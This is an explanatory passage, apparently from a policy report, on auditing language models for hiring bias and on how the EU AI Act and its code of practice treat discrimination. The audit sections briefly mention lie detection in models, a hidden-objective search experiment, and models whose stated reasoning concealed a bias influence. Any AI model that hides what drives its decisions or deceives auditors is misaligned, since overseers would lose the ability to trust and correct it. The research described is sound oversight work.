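A legal right to inspect training data would let regulators check it without relying on disclosure, but they would also need the computing power to do so. Downloading the English part of LAION-5B takes 6.2 terabytes of storage. With the computers available to them, Birhane and colleagues could check fewer than 1% of the captions in either dataset.

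## Testing language models for bias in hiring

Auditors usually test a finished language model for bias in hiring with a paired test. They make copies of a résumé that differ only in a signal of race or sex, such as the name, and ask the model about each copy separately. If the answers differ consistently across thousands of résumés, the signal is the likely cause.

Economists developed this method to test human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes a field experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Within the same company, applicants with distinctively white names heard back 1.6 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names.

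### Calculating the gap

Suppose a model judges 1,000 pairs of résumés, with a white-sounding name on one copy and a Black-sounding name on the other.

| | Black name advanced | Black name rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White name advanced | 460 | 40 | 500 |
| White name rejected | 20 | 480 | 500 |
| Total | 480 | 520 | 1,000 |

The model advances 50% of the white names and 48% of the Black names, a gap of 2 points. The gap comes entirely from the 60 of the 1,000 pairs in which the two names get different answers. The model advances only the white name in 40 of those pairs and only the Black name in 20, and (40 − 20)/1,000 is 2%.

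The standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance, is:

SE = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

Here b is the number of pairs in which only the white name advanced, c is the number in which only the Black name did, and n is the total number of pairs. The standard error is 0.77 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, from 0.5 to 3.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. With the same proportions but only 100 pairs, the interval would run from −2.8 to 6.8 points, and the auditor couldn't tell which group the model favoured.

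Pairing greatly reduces the sample an auditor needs, because both copies have the same qualifications. In this example, getting the margin of error down to 2 points takes about 570 pairs. Comparing two separate groups of applicants would take about 4,800 people in each group.

A paired test shows whether the model treats people differently because of a name, which is different from what the impact ratios in New York's hiring audits measure. It can't detect a neutral-looking rule that hurts one group, such as marking down career breaks, because both copies contain the same break. Impact ratios for real applicants could reveal that rule's effect, but they might miss the gap in the example, where the ratio is 0.96, close enough to 1 to seem acceptable.

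### Which groups the models favour

Early studies found bias in different directions. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reviews several from 2024. An and colleagues found that language models favoured white over Hispanic applicants when writing emails about hiring decisions. Wilson and Caliskan tested three models that match résumés to jobs and found that the models favoured female names in only 11.1% of cases. But JobFair, another 2024 study, found that seven of the ten models it tested were biased against men in at least one industry, according to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026).

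Gao and colleagues ran a much larger test on 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They used 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in all. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview. A similar test for sex used 48,048 pairs and 13 of the models. Six of the models show the range of results, in percentage points:

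| Model | Released | White rate minus Black rate | 95% interval | Male rate minus female rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.82 to +2.43 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 | −0.73 to +0.02 | −5.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −3.50 to −2.51 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −1.42 to −0.66 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 | −0.48 to +0.21 | +0.11 |
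| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −1.91 to −1.29 | −0.67 |

The oldest model favoured white and male applicants. Of the 13 newer ones, nine favoured Black applicants and four showed no clear racial gap, although two of the nine results could be due to chance given how many models the study tested. Ten of the 12 newer models tested for sex bias favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers overcorrected in post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and their comparison includes only one older model.

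Most of these gaps are small by the standards of employment law. Claude 3 Haiku advanced about 25% of applicants, so its 5.8-point gap gives men an impact ratio of about 0.79, just under the four-fifths guideline. Every other gap in the study implies a ratio above 0.9.

A small average gap can also hide many inconsistent decisions. GPT-oss-120b had a racial gap of only 0.16 points, but it gave the two copies different answers in 2,803 pairs, with 1,382 favouring the white name and 1,421 the Black one. It advanced only about 13% of applicants, so more than 40% of the white-named applicants it advanced had a Black-named copy that it rejected. Some of these reversals may be random, because a model can answer the same request differently even on settings meant to prevent this. Testing each copy several times would show how many.

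### The same model can favour different groups

Keita and colleagues found a bias towards men when they asked about pay. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

Besides having different names and pronouns, the male versions of the résumés used words such as "decisive" and the female versions used words such as "empathetic", to imitate how people often describe men and women. Keita and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on 300 résumés and four models, swapping the names and the descriptions separately. When the models played an ordinary recruiter, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate by 1.2% to 1.5% in three models, while the male-coded words raised it in all four. When the prompt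 described a senior recruiter with fairness training, the name had a clear effect in only one model, but the words still affected the estimate in all four.

GPT-4o-mini, which was in both studies, favoured women for interviews by 1.85 points but gave the male résumés higher salaries. The second experiment suggests the salary gap came from the descriptions, since the male name had no clear effect in this model. A DeepSeek model also favoured women for interviews in one study and gave male names higher salaries in the other, though the two studies may have used different versions. An auditor who tested only one of these tasks could easily reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

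Another design adds a résumé with no name. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that some models scored named résumés lower than the nameless copy, while others scored them higher. A test that only compares groups with each other would miss this. The choice of names also matters, because a name can suggest a person's income, education or citizenship. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) used 320 first names across eight groups, so a few unusual names are less likely to determine the result.

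### Realistic prompts bring bias back

Employers can tell a model to ignore race and sex, and in simple tests this works. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) confirmed that four anti-bias instructions reduced the gaps between groups to almost nothing. They then kept the instructions but added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

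When the prompt included details about Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended interviews for Black applicants 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for white applicants. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The largest gap in any test was 12 points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over white applicants and women over men. The researchers suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description caused the bias, but deleting it made little difference.

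Removing names isn't a reliable fix either. Karvonen and Marks added a college affiliation to anonymous résumés and found that models favoured applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The colleges differ in more than racial makeup, but a correction based only on race also shrank this gap, which suggests the models were inferring race.

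A recruiter reading the models' explanations would not have noticed this bias. Changing the signal of race or sex reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, but its written reasoning never mentioned either.

These experiments simplify hiring, since they mostly left out detailed job descriptions, but they show that an employer's wording can create a gap the developer never saw.

### Removing bias from inside the model

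Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The method works as follows:

1. Run the model on many texts about white people and many about Black people, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other. After some rescaling, this gives a direction, u, along which the model's activations differ by race.
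3. Find the midpoint, m, between the two groups' average positions along that direction.
4. Whenever the model reads a résumé, move its activations to the midpoint and leave everything else alone.

For an activation v, the last step is v′ = v − (v·u − m)u, where u is the unit vector for the direction, v·u is the activation's position along it, and m is the midpoint between the two group averages. If the white average is 3 and the Black average is 1, the edit moves every résumé's activation to position 2. The model can no longer use that direction to distinguish the groups. The researchers did the same for sex.

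They tested the edit on four models with publicly available weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Gaps as large as 11 points fell below 1 point in most cases and below 2.5 in all. The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. It also worked across different companies and prompts, whereas anti-bias instructions failed when the prompt changed.

This is better evidence for a remedy than for a new way to measure bias, because the researchers still used paired tests to find the gaps. Most employers couldn't apply the remedy to a commercial model themselves, since they can only send the model prompts. The remedy also doesn't address disparate impact that comes from real differences between résumés, such as career breaks.

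### Question benchmarks and system cards

Developers often use a cheaper kind of test, in which a model answers standard questions about social groups. One of the best known is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. A typical question might mention an older and a younger colleague and ask which one is bad with computers. One version leaves out the information needed to answer, so the right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks the older colleague is relying on a stereotype. Another version includes that information, to check whether the model follows the facts even when they contradict the stereotype.

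Suppose a model correctly answers "can't tell" to 90 of 100 unanswerable questions, and 8 of its 10 mistakes follow the stereotype. The bias score is the share of mistakes that follow the stereotype minus the share that don't, multiplied by the error rate: (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.1 = 0.06. A model that always answers "can't tell" to these questions scores zero, even if it would treat two job applicants differently.

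Keita and colleagues cite evidence of this weakness from a 2025 study by Sorokovikova and colleagues, which found negligible bias in benchmark answers but much more in advice on salary negotiation. Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting*, criticise templates and multiple-choice questions as too simple and generate realistic open-ended questions instead. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) examined real conversations, using a second language model to check whether a chatbot's replies varied with the user's name.

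BBQ still appears in system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, covers it in about three of its more than 200 pages. The results come under "bias and integrity", next to political even-handedness, in a chapter on safeguards that also covers child safety and self-harm. The card's table of contents lists no hiring test. A June 2026 card from Anthropic is arranged the same way. The company therefore counts bias among its "standard set of safety evaluations", but reports weapons and loss-of-control risks in a separate chapter under a separate policy.

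### What each kind of access reveals

The paired tests by Gao and colleagues needed only black-box access. An auditor with more access can answer other questions.

| Access to | What an auditor can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | The size and direction of a gap on the prompts tested | Its cause, and whether the company answered honestly |
| Internals | Whether the model represents race or sex, and how to remove the effect | What happens to real applicants |
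| Training data | Stereotypes or missing groups that the model may learn from | Whether later training weakened or reversed them |
| Employer's records | Impact ratios, and how well the people hired did the job | How well the rejected applicants would have done |

The direction of a model's bias is hard to predict from its training data. If Gao and colleagues are right about post-training, an auditor who found that a model's data favoured white applicants could wrongly predict that the finished model would favour them too.

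In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much each resource helps with three kinds of audit. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the information those networks received.

In the first task, the auditor used between 4 and 100 queries to estimate the difference in selection rates between two groups. With enough computing power, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while access to the model's internals reduced it by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because the difference is between two averages of the model's outputs, and more queries give better estimates of those averages.

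The second task was to detect cheating by a developer who sometimes reported the model's answer to a different question. An auditor that saw only the final decisions did no better than chance, however many queries it made. Several kinds of deeper access each improved the results.

The third task was to detect lies by language models. Goyal and colleagues scored auditors on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An auditor trained on 3,000 conversations without access to the model's internals scored 0.90. One with 100 conversations and access to a single layer of the internals scored 0.92, and one with 3,000 conversations and that layer scored 0.98. But even the best-equipped auditors averaged 0.67 on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on.

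The first two tasks used tiny models with five inputs, so the exact figures won't apply to a commercial hiring tool, but the pattern probably will because a selection rate depends only on outputs.

### How many queries an audit needs

Queries cost money, and a company may limit how many an auditor can make. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) tested an auditor that makes one query at a time and stops once the evidence is strong enough. The models predicted people's incomes, and the fairness rule allowed a gap of at most 5 percentage points between men's and women's rates of positive predictions.

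When the true gap was about 17 points, the auditor needed roughly 200 queries on average. When the gap was about 9 points, the auditor needed around 2,400, and at least a quarter of the audits reached no verdict within the limit of 4,000. The average fell to about 700 when the auditor could see the model's raw numerical scores instead of just its decisions.

Auditing error rates was harder. The researchers compared how often the models correctly identified high-income men and high-income women. When the true gap was about 8 points, 70% to 80% of audits in which the auditor saw only the models' decisions were inconclusive. Richer outputs didn't consistently help, and the auditor also had to know each person's actual income.

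Audits are least reliable when the gap is close to the legal limit. Claude 3 Haiku's 5.8-point gap would exceed a 5-point limit, and the 48,048 pairs that Gao and colleagues used were enough to show it. With 2,000 pairs, or 4,000 queries, the confidence interval would have run from about 4.4 to 7.2 points, so the audit could not have shown whether the gap was over the limit. A regulator that sets a limit also has to decide how large the audit must be and what happens when the result is inconclusive.

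### How a company can cheat

A company can also pass an audit and then change the model. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) calculates how much worse the new model could be if it only has to give the same answers on the cases the auditor checked.

Suppose a tool screens 1,000 men and 1,000 women and advances 500 of each. To favour men as much as possible, the company would advance the 500 rejected men and reject the 500 selected women. If the auditor had checked 200 of those 1,000 people, the company could still change the decisions for the other 800, creating a gap of 80 percentage points between men's and women's selection rates. With groups of equal size, the largest possible gap is (N − B)/s, where N is the number of decisions worth changing, B is the number of people audited and s is the size of each group. In this example, the auditor would have to check at least 1,000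 people, half of everyone screened, to rule out cheating.

This is a worst case because it assumes that the company knows which cases the auditor checked and can build a model that gives any pattern of answers. Verma and colleagues found smaller effects with ordinary models, and an employer who advanced almost no women would soon attract attention. But the result shows why a certificate from one audit is weak evidence about a tool that the vendor updates every month. Unannounced repeat audits, with new cases each time, would make this kind of cheating much harder.

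Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, designed an audit that still works when the company falsifies some comparisons between groups, as long as the chance of falsifying each one is below half. The audit needs more queries as the company cheats more.

### How much fairness and safety audits share

Bias testing and AI safety research share some methods. Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who co-wrote the hiring study, also helped build a dataset for testing lie detectors and led an experiment in which teams searched a language model for a hidden objective. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, but a team with only black-box access didn't. Researchers have used similar techniques for finding and editing directions in a model's activations to study honesty, refusals and race.

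Elicitation, the search for prompts that bring out a behaviour, also matters to both fairness auditing and safety testing. A harmless-looking answer to a simple prompt doesn't prove that a model is fair or safe. In the hiring tests, the models' reasoning didn't reveal an influence that the researchers knew was there. This is a concern for safety too, because some safety researchers hope to catch misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning.

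Safety tests and bias audits have different standards for failure. Giving working instructions for a biological weapon even once is a serious failure, however many other requests the model refuses, so safety testers look for the worst answer they can get. One rejected applicant isn't evidence of bias, which has to be measured across thousands of decisions, so bias auditors need a representative sample and a judgement about how large a gap to allow. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) sets no fixed limit for general-purpose models because their uses vary so much. It recommends testing under different conditions and disclosing more about how companies build and combine these systems.

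Bias audits also need data on real people to compare error rates or check whether a tool predicts job performance. Neither made-up résumés nor a model's internals can supply that data. Safety testers lack real-world data too, but they can often check directly whether a model can break into a test computer.

The case for combining the two audits is therefore strongest for detecting cheating and correcting bias, where access to internals helps most. It is weaker for measuring bias. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models through services that anyone can pay to use, so they didn't need a safety law to get access from the developers. To test a real hiring tool, they would have needed the vendor's prompts and the employers' records instead.

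## The EU AI Act and its code for general-purpose models

If a French company builds a hiring tool on an American developer's language model and sells it to European employers, the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require the French company to check its data for bias. The American developer has to assess whether its model could help someone build a weapon, but the code of practice that most leading developers have signed doesn't name discrimination among the risks they must assess. The Act treats fairness as part of product safety for the hiring tool but mostly leaves it out for the underlying model.

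### How a product-safety law came to protect rights

For lifts, toys and medical devices, EU lawmakers set general requirements, standards bodies work out the technical details, and manufacturers show that a product meets the requirements before they sell it. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from the think tank CSIS, describes the AI Act as the same type of law. The EU passed the Act under its power to regulate the single market, the usual basis for product rules.

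Product-safety laws normally deal with injuries and property damage. The AI Act covers these too, for example when an AI component in a medical device could fail and hurt a patient. But its Annex III also lists sensitive uses, including hiring, credit, education and policing. Hiring tools are listed because they can violate people's rights, even though they can't injure anyone. Article 1, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, gives the Act's purpose as protecting health, safety and fundamental rights.

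However, the Act doesn't call discrimination a safety problem. Its definition of a "safety component", which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended, refers only to the health and safety of persons or property. The same procedures protect rights as a separate interest. A government can therefore apply the methods of product safety to discrimination without accepting the broad sense of "safety".

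### What Article 10 requires of data

Article 10 applies to the data a provider uses to train, validate and test a high-risk system. The provider must:

- keep track of where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned it, and what the provider assumes it measures;
- examine the data for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination;
- take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases;
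- look for gaps in the data that would get in the way of compliance;
- use data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, for the people and places where the system will be used.

The duty to examine assumptions could have helped with the US health-care software, because its developer would have had to consider whether past spending was a good measure of illness.

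Lawmakers asked for special attention to bias where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. If police patrol the areas a model picks and make more arrests there, those arrests can make the next version more likely to pick the same areas.

Article 10 doesn't specify a fairness measure or a passing threshold, so it doesn't settle the kind of dispute that arose over COMPAS. It also focuses mainly on the data rather than the finished system. Two other articles partly make up for this. Article 9 requires providers to manage risks to fundamental rights, and Article 13 requires them to tell deployers, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups.

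Most providers of Annex III systems will assess their own compliance. Only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need an assessment by an outside body. Most European vendors could therefore comply without hiring an independent auditor or publishing impact ratios, both of which New York's law requires of employers.

European authorities will have more power to check the vendor's own assessment. Under Article 77, a national equality body, which specialises in discrimination, can obtain a system's documentation when it needs the documents to do its job. Under the 2026 amendments, these requests go through the market surveillance authority, the product-safety regulator, which must respond without undue delay. The equality body keeps any power it has under other laws to ask the company directly. If the documents aren't enough to tell whether a company has broken the law, the equality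 body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system.

### The fundamental-rights impact assessment

Article 10 puts its duties on the provider, who may not know how a customer will use the system. Article 27 therefore requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe:

1. how they will use the system, for how long and how often;
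2. which groups of people it is likely to affect, and what harm it could do them;
3. how people will oversee it;
4. what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results. Before using a model to choose claims for investigation, a welfare office would have to consider who bears the burden of needless investigations, as Amsterdam did voluntarily.

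A deployer can complete the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment by describing a risk of discrimination without measuring it, so the assessment is not a bias audit. It also applies to few private companies. Those who must do it are public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses a hiring tool doesn't have to.

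The 2026 amendments make the assessment easier to complete. A deployer can refer to the relevant parts of an assessment it has already done under data protection law, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, will produce a questionnaire. However, a deployer could copy across an assessment that dealt mainly with privacy and included little about discrimination.

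### Testing for racial bias under privacy law

An auditor has to know people's race to calculate an impact ratio by race. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bars organisations from processing data on race, religion, health, sexual orientation and a few other matters unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on that list, so an auditor could find bias against women, as in the Swedish benefits model, without relying on an exception.

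One exception allows processing for a substantial public interest that EU or national law recognises. The original AI Act used it to let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data for bias testing. The 2026 amendments replaced that provision with Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems and the providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The Commission had proposed allowing such processing where "necessary". Parliament and the Council raised the test to "strictly necessary", according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The EU's data protection authorities had recommended strict necessity in January 2026, the National Law Review reports.

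A company that relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions:

1. **Other data won't do.** The company has to show that it couldn't find and correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
2. **Limits on re-use.** It must restrict re-use of the data by technical means and protect it with state-of-the-art security, such as replacing names with codes.
3. **Controlled access.** Only authorised people bound to confidentiality may see the data, and the company must document access.
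4. **No sharing.** The company may not transfer the data to other parties or let them access it.
5. **Deletion.** The company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. **Written reasons.** Its records must explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have worked.

The first condition limits what a vendor can do with real applicants' data. A vendor testing whether its tool reacts to North African names can make paired résumés with invented names, so it would struggle to justify using real data on ethnicity. But paired résumés can't detect disparate impact, so the vendor would have a much better case for using real data to test for that.

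The ban on sharing could make independent audits difficult. An outside auditor of the kind New York requires might count as another party, even if it only looked at the data on the employer's computers. The ban also stops an employer from sending applicants' ethnicity data to the vendor that could correct the tool. Because Article 4a now covers deployers, the employer can at least run the test itself and send the vendor the results without the ethnicity data.

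Deletion protects applicants if the company later has a data breach, but it makes repeat audits harder. A company that deleted its ethnicity data after the first correction would have to collect new data to notice a reversal like the one in Amsterdam's welfare pilot.

Article 4a doesn't oblige applicants to state their ethnicity either, so European audits may lack the same data as New York's. For everyone except providers of high-risk systems, the article permits bias testing but doesn't require it. Lawyers for US lenders warn that voluntary tests can create evidence against a company, and European employers may well hear the same warning.

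### Later deadlines and unfinished standards

The Commission proposed the amendments on 19 November 2025, and they entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. They postponed the main duties for hiring, credit and the other Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The postponed duties include Article 10 and the fundamental-rights assessment. Article 4a already applies, so for the next year companies may use sensitive data to test for bias, but the Act doesn't require them to.

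The new duties don't apply to systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly. For example, a vendor that sells a hiring tool before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting them. However, vendors of tools for public authorities, and the authorities that use them, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Lawmakers gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Under EU product law, a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, lists prEN 18283, a European standard on managing bias, as planned. Work on it began in August 2024. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to deliver the Act's standards by the last quarter of 2026, according to Longterm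 Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*.

Companies have some guidance in the meantime. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023) describes methods for measuring bias throughout a system's life, and a 2024 specification covers how to treat unwanted bias in systems that sort cases or predict numbers. Neither creates the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would.

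DIN says the planned standard includes bias that is "unwanted" by the provider and deployer according to their own specification of the system. If the final text relies heavily on that idea, companies will largely decide what counts as bias. Northpointe, for example, could have specified that flags should be equally reliable for each race, and it would then have had no reason to treat unequal error rates as a fault.

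The Commission had wanted the new deadlines to depend on whether standards were ready, but Cuatrecasas reports that Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates. The duties will therefore apply in December 2027 even if the bias standard is late.

From 2 December 2026, the same amendments ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The difference in speed resembles LAION's response to its audits, when it removed abuse images but not stereotypes. A ban on abuse images is also easier to write because it doesn't require agreement on how large a gap between groups to allow.

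### Discrimination and the code's list of risks

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to be in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and attack.

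The Act leaves the details to a voluntary code of practice, which offers developers a recognised way to comply. Independent experts wrote the code for the Commission, and successive drafts changed the list of risks that every signatory must assess.

| Version | Risks on the main list | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | On the main list |
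| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyberattacks; the same weapons; manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | On the main list |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattacks; the same weapons; manipulation; loss of control | Optional |
| Final code, July 2025 | The same four | Not a named risk, but signatories must look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights |

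The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital rights group, thought even the first draft was too narrow because it covered only illegal discrimination, although Europe's equality bodies had looked at other grounds such as socio-economic status. CDT also worried that developers would give less attention to discrimination against small minorities.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gave examples of what it meant by discrimination, including the widespread use of a model in high-stakes automated decisions and the spread of a model's bias to many products that other companies build with it. It excluded lawful expression and the deliberate misuse of a model to discriminate.

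For each risk on the list, a signatory would have had to define levels of severity, including one it considered unacceptable, and explain what it would do at each. It would also have had to estimate when its models might get to the levels they hadn't yet reached. This works reasonably well for cyberattacks, where each new model may be able to break into harder targets. For discrimination, a developer would first have had to choose a task, a fairness measure and an acceptable gap. The same model can favour men on one task and women on another, so a single level of severity for the whole model might not mean much.

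The third draft moved discrimination to an optional list. Signatories had to consider a risk on that list if it was reasonably foreseeable, but select it for full assessment only if it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

### The dispute over the definition of systemic risk

The argument turns on Article 3(65), which defines systemic risk. The risk must:

1. be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models;
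2. have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole;
3. be able to spread widely through the products that companies build on the models.

A biased language model that thousands of employers use could easily meet the second and third conditions, but the drafters doubted that discrimination meets the first. In a statement accompanying the final text (included in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*), the chairs of the drafting groups called the first condition the "core component" of the definition. They had assumed that the duties would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, and they asked the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of AI capabilities.

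The hiring tests partly support the drafters. In the largest study, the oldest model favoured white applicants, while one of the newest showed no clear racial gap. A model can discriminate without being at the frontier, but only a highly capable one could give a novice much help with a biological weapon.

Eight people who had negotiated the Act objected in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They included Brando Benifei, Parliament's lead negotiator, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the Council. They wrote that making assessment of these risks voluntary "was never the intention" of the final negotiations. They argued that the code's drafters had confused deciding which models are covered, which depends partly on capability, with deciding which risks developers must assess. In their view, the developer of a covered model must assess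 all its systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights. They also cited Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which lists harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk.

The wording of Article 3(65) counts against the legislators' reading, because it requires the risk itself to be specific to high-impact capabilities. If capability mattered only for choosing which models to cover, that phrase would add little, since Article 51 already selects models by capability. But the drafters' reading leaves Recital 110's example with very little to refer to, and although a recital can't override an article, it is good evidence of what lawmakers meant. The second draft had also listed specificity to high-impact capabilities among its criteria, and still put discrimination on the main list.

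On a third reading, which reconciles the article with the recital, some discrimination could depend on advanced capabilities even if most does not. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) cites research on African American English which found that larger models can be more prejudiced against speakers of the dialect, even while understanding it better. Capability also affects how much people rely on a model. An employer is more likely to hand over the whole hiring process to a model that can read applications, conduct interviews and write the rejections. On this reading, a developer would have to show why a particular model's bias is not a systemic risk before leaving it out.

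CDT also cited the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* to argue that the third draft departed from an international consensus. That argument is weaker now because the report's 2026 edition dropped its section on bias, though only to focus on other risks.

The legislators' letter is relevant to the political argument for leaving fairness out of safety law. Its signatories came from centre-right, liberal, centre-left and Green parties, so support for assessing discrimination did not follow party lines in Europe, at least among the people who wrote this law.

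### Whether other laws cover the gap

The drafters also thought that risks on the optional list were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". These included the GDPR and two laws on large online companies, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. CDT went through them and found gaps:

- The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to systems, not to the models inside them. A product built on a biased model may not count as high-risk at all.
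- Where a product does count as high-risk, its provider has to manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through its own design or technical information. It may be unable to fix a bias in someone else's model.
- Article 10 reaches the general-purpose model's training data only if the same company provides both the model and the high-risk system.
- The Digital Services Act requires assessments of risks to fundamental rights only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
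- The Digital Markets Act covers only designated "gatekeeper" companies and requires no such assessment.

The GDPR helps with personal data, but European authorities decide case by case whether it applies to a trained model.

These objections are mostly right, but the AI Act gives the French vendor in the opening example more help than CDT's account suggests. Article 25, as amended in 2026, requires a provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its AI model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The amendments added fines for breaking this duty. From December 2027, the vendor could use the duty to ask the American developer for the results of bias tests or for access to run its own. The developer wouldn't have to retrain the model, however, and a small vendor may have little bargaining power.

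The gap is wider outside the high-risk list. A chatbot that tells users what salary to request probably doesn't count as a high-risk system, yet if it suggests lower figures to women, it could cost many of them money. Anti-discrimination law might not help either, because no employer has made a decision about them. If the model's developer doesn't assess this kind of bias, no other company in the chain has a clear duty under the AI Act to do so.

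In a joint letter on the third draft, CDT (2025) and other civil society groups also warned that external assessors would examine only the risks a developer had identified. They added that developers could decline to give downstream companies, such as the hiring vendor, information about optional risks they hadn't selected.

### What signatories have to do now

Under the final code, which has no optional list, every signatory must assess the four named risks and look for others that might be systemic. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation, explains that signatories compile a list based on broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights. A developer therefore has to consider those rights, but it can conclude that discrimination isn't specific to advanced capabilities and assess it no further. Signatories report their process to the AI Office, which could challenge that conclusion.

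Silva's review found that the framework of at least one signatory, Cohere, covers discrimination. Anthropic, another signatory, tests its models for bias but reports the results separately from the severe risks. A company that leaves discrimination out of its safety framework may still test for it, but it hasn't committed in that framework to a level of discrimination at which it would hold back a model.

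Naming a risk in the code may influence what companies assess. Google added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, two months after the final code named it. Google might have done this anyway, but none of the largest developers then made a comparable change for discrimination.

Signing the code doesn't settle what the law requires. Lawmakers noted in the amending regulation that codes of practice have limited legal effect and create no presumption that a company complies. The Commission could take a broader view of systemic risk in its own guidance, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what Article 3(65) means.

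Enforcement is mostly separate too. National authorities will supervise most high-risk systems, while the AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The main exception is when a company builds a high-risk system on its own model. If the American developer sold a hiring tool built on its model, the AI Office would usually oversee both the tool's bias duties and the model's systemic risks.

That overlap could eventually test the argument that fairness work draws scarce experts away from severe risks. The code's chairs were already worried about staffing and recommended that the AI Office's safety unit grow to 100 people within an AI Act team of 200. But the duties on high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027, so enforcing fairness under those rules can't yet have taken staff away from work on weapons or loss of control.

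## China's generative AI safety standard

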